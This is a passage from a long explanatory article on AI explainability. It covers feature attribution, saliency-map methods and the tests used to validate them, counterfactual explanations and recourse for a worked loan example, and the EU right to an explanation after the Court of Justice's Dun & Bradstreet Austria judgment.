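The theorem is consistent with Shapley values being calculated correctly and dividing the gap between a prediction and a baseline. Users may also still be able to infer how the model behaves if they know more about it than the attribution tells them. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. If the lender has constrained its network so that higher income never lowers the score, as Equifax does, a model whose score falls as income rises is impossible. But the lender then already knows the direction from the constraint, so the attribution adds nothing on that point. The gradient is reliable for very small changes.

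For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model responds to a 5 per cent change in ten features, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the inputs. For the loan model, a single run shows that clearing the late payments brings the score to 520.

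Bilodeau and colleagues take their main example of the risk from medicine. A 2021 study of cancer trials used Shapley values to judge which eligibility rules affected the measured benefit of a treatment, and concluded that rules with values near zero had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this does not follow. Their theorem does not fit this case well, because it concerns features with many possible values, while a trial either applies a rule or does not. But Huang and Marques-Silva's fourth feature supports the objection, because it is a yes-or-no input that matters and yet has a Shapley value of zero.

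Sarpong and Commey (2026) overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They defend attribution more usefully by arguing that most disputes over which method is correct are badly posed, because the methods answer different questions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their ten-item reporting checklist would help an auditor, but it does little for an applicant who receives two reasons and no numbers.

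*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) attributes predictions to groups of features instead. It proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions with one number per feature fail, even for very simple functions, and that group attributions can succeed. A grouped explanation of the loan score would assign 80 points to income and 200 to debt and late payments together, without dividing the joint 40. The lender would then have to decide whether that group counts as one reason or two.

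## Heat maps for image classifiers and how they were tested

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, contains about 150,000 numbers. A list of attributions that long would be too long to be useful, so researchers draw them as a picture of the same size, in which the colour or brightness of each point shows the contribution of the corresponding pixel. This picture is called a heat map or saliency map.

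### Image classifiers after 2012

Demand for heat maps followed a sudden improvement in the accuracy of image classifiers. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a deep convolutional network had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, against 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs, and later layers filter those grids again. The filters are set by training, so the designers know the arithmetic but not which patterns the filters detect. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without this knowledge, better models could be developed only by trial and error.

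In a simple form of ablation, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest activation map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The method requires running the network once for each position of the square.

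### Plain gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, found a much faster method. The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Software for training networks already computes gradients by working backwards from the output, and one backward pass gives them for every pixel at once. Each pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three gradients, ignoring signs:

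$$M_{ij} = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|,$$

where $S$ is the class score and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, although its network had been trained only on labels, not outlines. The most salient pixels provided a sample of the object's colours and the least salient a sample of the background's, which a standard program used to separate the two. The error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which had been trained on marked locations. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. This is weaker evidence that they explain the classifier, because a classifier may rely on the background, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow.

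A gradient also measures only the effect of a tiny change. If a network's score for a class is already near its maximum, slightly altering the pixels that raised it may barely change the score, so those pixels get a gradient near zero.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced, starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, until it reaches the pixels. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the method conserves the total, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the score. A common version of the rule, used on microscope images of tissue in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, is

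$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(s_j)}\, R_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{i} z_{ij}.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ has received. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. If the contributions are 3 and −1, it passes back 12 and −4, and the negative share counts as evidence against the class. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large. The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits this but loses a little relevance. The tissue study used a different rule for the convolutional layers, so the user has to choose rules as well as a method.

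Grad-CAM, published by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues in 2016, stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. In the notation of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, it works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the activation maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Give each map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial S / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
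3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative results to zero: $\max\big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$.
4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the photograph.

Suppose one map responds to ears and has a weight of 2 for the class "dog", while another responds to grass and has a weight of −1. A cell with an ear activation of 3 and a grass activation of 1 gets 5. A cell with only grass gets zero, because negative totals are set to zero. The heat map shows a smooth patch of colour without fine detail, because the last grid is coarse (7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50, a widely used network).

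Guided Backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. It computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map to show detail within the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the weakness of plain gradients with a network that has one input:

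$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give the only input no credit for an output of 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

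From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. For a photograph with a black baseline, the calculation amounts to fading the picture in from black and averaging each pixel's gradient over the stages.

In the loan model, the debt ratio averages 0.4 and late payments average 1 along the line from the reference applicant to the refused one. The average slope is −300 for debt and −70 for late payments. Multiplying by the changes of 0.2 and 2 gives −60 and −140, and income gets −80. All three match the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different results for a function such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the line,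 while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

They designed the method to satisfy two axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation violate this.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Relevance propagation violates this.

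Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients is linear in the model, gives nothing to features the model ignores, and produces attributions that sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Integrating along many other paths from the baseline would also give attributions with these properties. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but averaging over several paths can do so too, and Shapley values are such an average.

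Whether implementation invariance is desirable depends on the purpose of the explanation, as in the example of the two lenders who got identical scores, one from a formula and the other from a table. A developer who wants to know how the network computes its answer would not consider it a flaw that relevance propagation lacks this property.

The method requires little enough computation to be practical for photographs. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, which users can check themselves. A Shapley calculation on an image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

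### How the baseline changes a map

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A pixel that has the baseline's colour therefore gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it.

Suppose a classifier detects black beetles on white paper by subtracting the beetle's brightness from the paper's, where black is 0 and white is 1. A photograph of a beetle scores 1 and any uniform image scores 0, so black, grey and white images all seem to be neutral baselines.

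| Baseline | Attribution to the paper | Attribution to the beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | ½ | ½ |
| White | 0 | 1 |

With a black baseline, the heat map highlights the paper but not the beetle, and with a white baseline it does the reverse. All three maps satisfy every axiom.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores close to zero and that carries no signal. They use a black image for photographs and accept that random noise would also qualify, though black may show edges more cleanly. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred copy of the picture as another option. The choice of baseline matters for chest X-rays because healthy lungs look dark, and with a black baseline the darkest areas can get almost no attribution.

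### The classifier that recognised horses by a tag

Heat maps have still exposed faults that accuracy figures did not show. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. The relevance was concentrated on a photographer's tag that appeared near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

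The classifier was an older type, not a deep network, but relevance propagation works on both. Testing the classifier on other photographs from the same collection would not have revealed the fault, because many of those had the tag too. The heat map suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag, and pasting the tag into other images confirmed it. This fault was easy to recognize from location alone, because a tag is not part of a horse. When a map highlights the horse's head, it is still unclear what the classifier found there.

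### Replacing the weights with random ones

Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms because they could not devise an experiment that distinguished errors in the map from errors in the model or side effects of altering the picture. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more modest test, which checks whether an explanation of a trained network changes when the network loses what it has learned. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot help anyone find faults in the network. Researchers later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity.

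The first version of the test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's weights with random numbers in steps, from the output back to the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. After each step, the test recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals using several measures of similarity. One of these was rank correlation, which shows how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance.

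In the second version, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The team then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test on two small image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

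Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the team randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On the network with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

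Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when the team ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from black, which copies the picture into the map even when the gradients are random, and a person glancing at the map could easily mistake that copy for an explanation.

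Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures had biased the result. Most ImageNet photographs show one centred object, and a digit image contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the object because nothing else is there, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights the object. The two maps can therefore agree even if the method works.

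They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes, which it did correctly about 77 per cent of the time. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for one with random weights. Tests on digits with added geometric shapes gave similar results.

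These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, although the evidence is example maps that readers have to judge by eye. They give less reason to trust the method on ordinary photographs, where it originally failed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the test may be too weak to tell good methods apart, because both methods pass it on their tasks.

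### Removing pixels and retraining

A stricter test erases the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses. But the classifier was not trained on images with erased pixels, so its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they erased 90 per cent of the pixels at random, the accuracy of a trained ImageNet classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, while a new network trained on equally damaged images reached 63.53 per cent.

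Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks for every comparison:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, five times over, and average the test accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after erasing pixels at random or by an edge detector's ranking. A better map causes a larger loss.

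The team tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of food), which required 540 altered sets of images. The table gives the percentage accuracy after removing 90 per cent of the pixels.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
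| Plain gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. The two successful methods make 15 copies of the photograph, each with random noise added, and compute a map for each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring, failed badly. On Birdsnap, the new networks still scored 65.02 per cent when the photographs were missing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest.

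The basic methods failed partly because they ranked large negative values last. The benchmark therefore left those pixels in the picture, although the network may have relied on them heavily. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues had ignored signs from the start, so the table slightly understates how well their version of the gradient map performs. Squaring alone does not account for the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which the team did not explain.

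Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, the lender's file records late payments twice. If its model uses only the first entry, a correct attribution gives the credit to that entry. But if the lender deletes it and retrains, the new model will use the other entry and lose no accuracy. Neighbouring pixels duplicate each other similarly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and remove pixels in stages to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Still, ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels contained that the remaining ones lack, which may differ from what the original network used.

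ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two later papers did, on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while Integrated Gradients did poorly despite its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that new networks kept their full accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation were removed. Grad-CAM again did well, slightly better than the paper's own method. The paper suggests that smoothness was the reason, because the difference disappeared when its own maps were blurred.

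Blurring a map makes the test erase whole regions, which leaves fewer neighbouring pixels to fill the gaps, but it adds no information about the classifier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth by construction, so its good scores may partly reflect that bias.

### When the tests disagree

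In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with erasing parts of the picture without retraining the classifier. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred copies, which keep the colours and so look more natural than grey holes. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation were substantially better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients at finding the regions that affected the classifier's output. Guided Backpropagation had done worse than both of these on the randomisation test.

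Binder and colleagues trace the conflict to two features of the randomisation test, one of which is that it gives noisy heat maps high scores. A method that produced new random noise for every network would score almost perfectly, because the heat maps would be unrelated to each other. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their good score.

The other is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its behaviour. Areas that produced strong activity in the untouched lower layers will probably still dominate the output, and areas that those layers filter out cannot affect it. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake was irrelevant before and after they randomised the upper layers. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activity past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised a layer with a skip connection around it in ResNet-34, the class scores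 stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too.

The paper was written mostly by researchers who also helped to introduce relevance propagation, which benefits from the argument, but readers can check the mathematics. The point about lower layers is less convincing for the last step of the original test, when no trained layer remained and Guided Backpropagation still showed no change. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that even a random network picks out a lone object, fits that result better.

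Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to changes in the model. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. They also report a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

Erasing pixels without retraining is better suited to explaining a particular classifier because it tests that classifier, whereas ROAR tests new models retrained on the altered images. But the result depends on what replaces the erased pixels, as Binder and colleagues concede. A method that does well with several kinds of replacement would deserve more confidence than the winner of any one benchmark.

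Researchers still use the randomisation test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier that divides a photograph into patches and produces its own heat map. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, which the researchers take as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' reasoning, it is only a sign that the maps depend on the weights. Maps that depend on the weights can still mislead, because an attacker can produce almost any heat map while barely changing the prediction, as Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey.

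### Heat maps in medicine

Errors matter more with medical images, but specialists can mark the signs of disease in them, so a heat map can be compared with those marks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic damage to the retina. In the photograph they present, the attributions fall on a few spots that match lesions visible to a human. The edges of the lesions have positive values and the interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network responds to the boundaries. One photograph is very little evidence, however, and agreement with a doctor's view measures how plausible a map is. If the network relied on something else, an accurate map would disagree with the doctor.

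In *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (2025), Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues reviewed 43 papers published between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 44 per cent proposed any validation centred on the people who would use the explanations. As an illustration, they applied Grad-CAM and a refinement, Grad-CAM++, to chest X-rays. Both methods highlighted the heart in a patient whose heart was enlarged. They caution that doctors still need to confirm that such regions reflect the disease and not an accidental correlation.

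When a heat map highlights the heart, the network may be measuring the heart's size or detecting a pacemaker. To find out which, a hospital could edit the pacemaker out of the X-ray, or add one to a healthy patient's X-ray, and run the classifier again, as Lapuschkin's team did with the tag.

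## The right to an explanation in European law

A hospital that doubts a heat map can run tests on its own classifier, but a person rejected by a company's model depends on what the company chooses or is required to disclose. In the European Union, that requirement comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

The leading case on the right to an explanation began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful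 information about the logic of the assessment. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

It had also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good. That explanation was neither faithful nor plausible, since it contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain.

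CK won in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough, although it had provided no new information. CK challenged that conclusion, and in 2022 the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what information the company had to give her.

### Whether the GDPR contains the right

Academics began arguing in 2016 over whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding preamble, where recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Articles 13 and 14 require a company that obtains personal data to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Article 15 entitles people to request the same information. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal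 or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, people can usually demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the right to an explanation exists. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) sets out the reasoning: Articles 13 to 15 give people a right to know the logic behind automated decisions, so this knowledge is one of the "legitimate interests" that Article 22(3) requires companies to safeguard, and recital 71 shows that the legislators intended this to include an explanation of the decision.

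Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the General Data Protection Regulation does not give people a right to an explanation of individual automated decisions. That right appears only in a recital, which is not binding, and legislators had removed it from the binding text during drafting. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to provide information when it obtains the data, usually before it has made any decision, so the information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they interpreted them the same way. On this reading, people have only a "right to be informed".

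A right to be informed would entitle the applicant refused by the invented lender to learn that it considers income, debt and late payments (a global explanation), while a right to an explanation would entitle them to learn why their own application scored 360 (a local explanation). The timing argument is convincing for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, because someone can make an access request after a refusal.

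Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different problem in 2017: even an accurate attribution means little to a person who cannot use it to contest the decision, correct the data or object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a gap that no statute closes.

### Counterfactual explanations

Two of the sceptics proposed a method with that use in mind. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, still held that the GDPR created no binding right to an explanation. But they wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, using information a company could provide without publishing its model. Their method, the counterfactual explanation, states which changes to the input would have produced a different output, for example "you would have received the loan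 if your income had been €45,000".

There are usually many such changes, so the method searches for the smallest. For a model $f$, a refused input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, it chooses

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term measures how far the output for the altered input $x'$ is from the desired output, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the real person's data. In practice, a program minimises the sum with a small $\lambda$ and then increases $\lambda$, which gives the squared term more weight, until the output is close enough to the desired one.

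Income and debt ratios come in different units, so the distance has to put them on a common scale. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$: the median of how far people's values lie from the median value. A few extremely rich applicants would inflate a standard deviation but hardly affect this measure. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them first, also favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to read.

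The paper tested the method on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades. For some Black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their test score, which shows that the predictions depended on race. If the counterfactuals had left race unchanged, the predictions could still have depended on it, because a smaller change to something else might have been enough.

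### Four ways to get the loan

The invented applicant has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.5 and 2 late payments, and needs 600 points. Suppose the median absolute deviations are 8 for income, 0.1 for the debt ratio and 1 for late payments. Each row of the table scores exactly 600.

| Counterfactual | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone changes | 90 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
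| No late payments, higher income | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| No late payments, less debt | 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| No debt, slightly higher income | 40 | 0 | 2 | 6.25 |

The late payments have the largest Shapley value, at −140, but removing them alone gives a score of 520 and another refusal. An attribution does not show where the pass mark lies, whereas each counterfactual is a complete set of changes that would have been enough for approval. Anyone who can run the model can also check a counterfactual easily.

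The method would report the second row, since no other passing application is closer. But this choice depends on how much applicants differ from one another. If debt ratios varied twice as much, with a median absolute deviation of 0.2, the fourth row would become the nearest, at 3.75. The applicant would then get different advice from the same model because other people's debt ratios varied more. Without scaling, the third row would be nearest, because a change of 0.4 in a ratio is much smaller than a change of 20 in income. The model therefore does not determine the distance measure, just as it does not determine the baseline of an attribution or LIME's kernel width.

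The second row has a more practical fault. It gives the lender's actual reason for refusing, but the applicant cannot undo two late payments and can only wait for them to drop off the record.

### From counterfactuals to recourse

Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu dealt with this in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019) by searching only among changes that a person can make. Users of their program specify which features are fixed, which can change in only one direction, and how difficult each change is. For a linear model, the program finds the easiest set of changes that would lead to approval, or proves that none exists.

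Once late payments are fixed at 2, the loan model becomes linear, and the condition for approval is

$$\text{income} \geq 40 + 100 \times \text{debt ratio}.$$

Only the first and last rows of the table remain possible. An applicant living on a fixed pension of 30 has no recourse, because paying off every debt would raise the score only to 560. The lender could run this check on everyone it refuses and count how many have no recourse. An American adverse action notice would not show that an applicant is in this position.

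Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that recourse should also account for the effects of an action. A counterfactual compares two inputs, but someone who changes one feature in real life often changes others. The refused applicant has an income of 30,000 and a debt ratio of 0.5, so they owe 15,000. If their income rises while the debt stays the same, the ratio falls. When both effects are counted, an income of about 64,000 is enough, so someone who saw only the 90,000 in the first row might give up unnecessarily.

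In this example, the causal link is simple division. Most causal links are less certain. A better-paid job may also lead to fewer late payments, but nobody can determine the size of that effect from a credit file. This kind of recourse is therefore only as reliable as the causal assumptions behind it.

Recourse also assumes that the lender will keep its promise to approve applicants who follow its advice. If it retrains the model next year, an applicant who did so may miss the new pass mark. The advice may also help the applicant but hurt the lender if it raises the score without making repayment more likely. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, therefore describe recourse as changing both the decision and the underlying fact, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it.

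### What the Court of Justice decided

Before the Court could answer the Vienna court, it had to close a gap in the GDPR's coverage. A credit agency could say that it had only calculated a score and decided nothing, while the lender that made the decision did not know how the score was calculated. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, and the agency then owes the explanation (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*).

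That left the question of what the explanation must contain. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had drawn up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify all this. In the example of the invented lender, any applicant could have used the items on the list to repeat the calculation by hand.

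In its judgment of February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice decided that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result. The Court reasoned that the explanation serves the right in Article 22 to contest an automated decision, which people cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It cited recital 71 in support. The outcome is close to what Goodman and Flaxman had argued for, although the Court relied mainly on the right of access in Article 15.

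The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The company therefore had to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the favourable score the company had sent CK. A company must provide an explanation even when its model is complex.

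But the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's approach. It held that handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation that told CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed eight years earlier.

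The suggestion leaves a company a lot of freedom. The judgment does not require the company to report the nearest counterfactual or a feasible one. Every row of the loan table fits the suggestion, including the two that the applicant cannot act on. The statement that clearing the late payments would have raised the score to 520 probably fits it too.

It is also unclear how CK could find out whether a new explanation was true. The Vienna court had pointed out that a right to information is of little use if a company can give false information undetected, as seemed to have happened here. The Court of Justice confirmed that people can check whether the data held about them are correct, but it did not give them the formula or the comparison scores that would let them check the calculation.

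The judgment is firmer on trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

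Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the result a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest such decisions, because the Court excluded in-depth technical information and introduced a burdensome procedure for balancing interests. That seems right about CK herself, who spent years in court over €10 a month. The procedure may do more good through the authorities, because an authority that receives the formula can test whether the explanation matches it. An individual could rarely do that, even with the formula.

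### Newer rights in the AI Act and consumer credit law

Two newer laws also contain explanation rights, in Article 86 of the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive. The directive's provisions apply from November 20, 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
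|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions with such effects, based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
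| Who must explain | The company that controls the data processing | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |

The directive covers more credit decisions than the GDPR. If a loan officer weighs a score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the decision may fall outside the GDPR even after the SCHUFA ruling. Górski points out that the directive applies if automated processing played some part. Consumers can also request human intervention and a review of the decision, and express their point of view. The explanation must be "clear and comprehensible", but the directive does not define the "logic" it must cover. Because the wording resembles the GDPR's, national courts will probably look to the CK judgment.

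Article 86 covers the widest range of subjects, including recruitment and some kinds of insurance. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. CK may have reduced its role in other areas too. In *Right to explanation*, Radtke asks what Article 86 now adds to the GDPR. It most likely adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision with a system's help, such as when a recruiter reads a ranking of candidates and then chooses one.

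Article 86's start date is uncertain. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in such fields until December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is among the remedies in a different chapter, which suggests that the right took effect in August 2026 as planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A company could argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until those rules apply. This could matter a great deal to a rejected job applicant, but it matters little to a refused borrower because the GDPR and the directive cover credit anyway.

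### Explanation, justification and evidence

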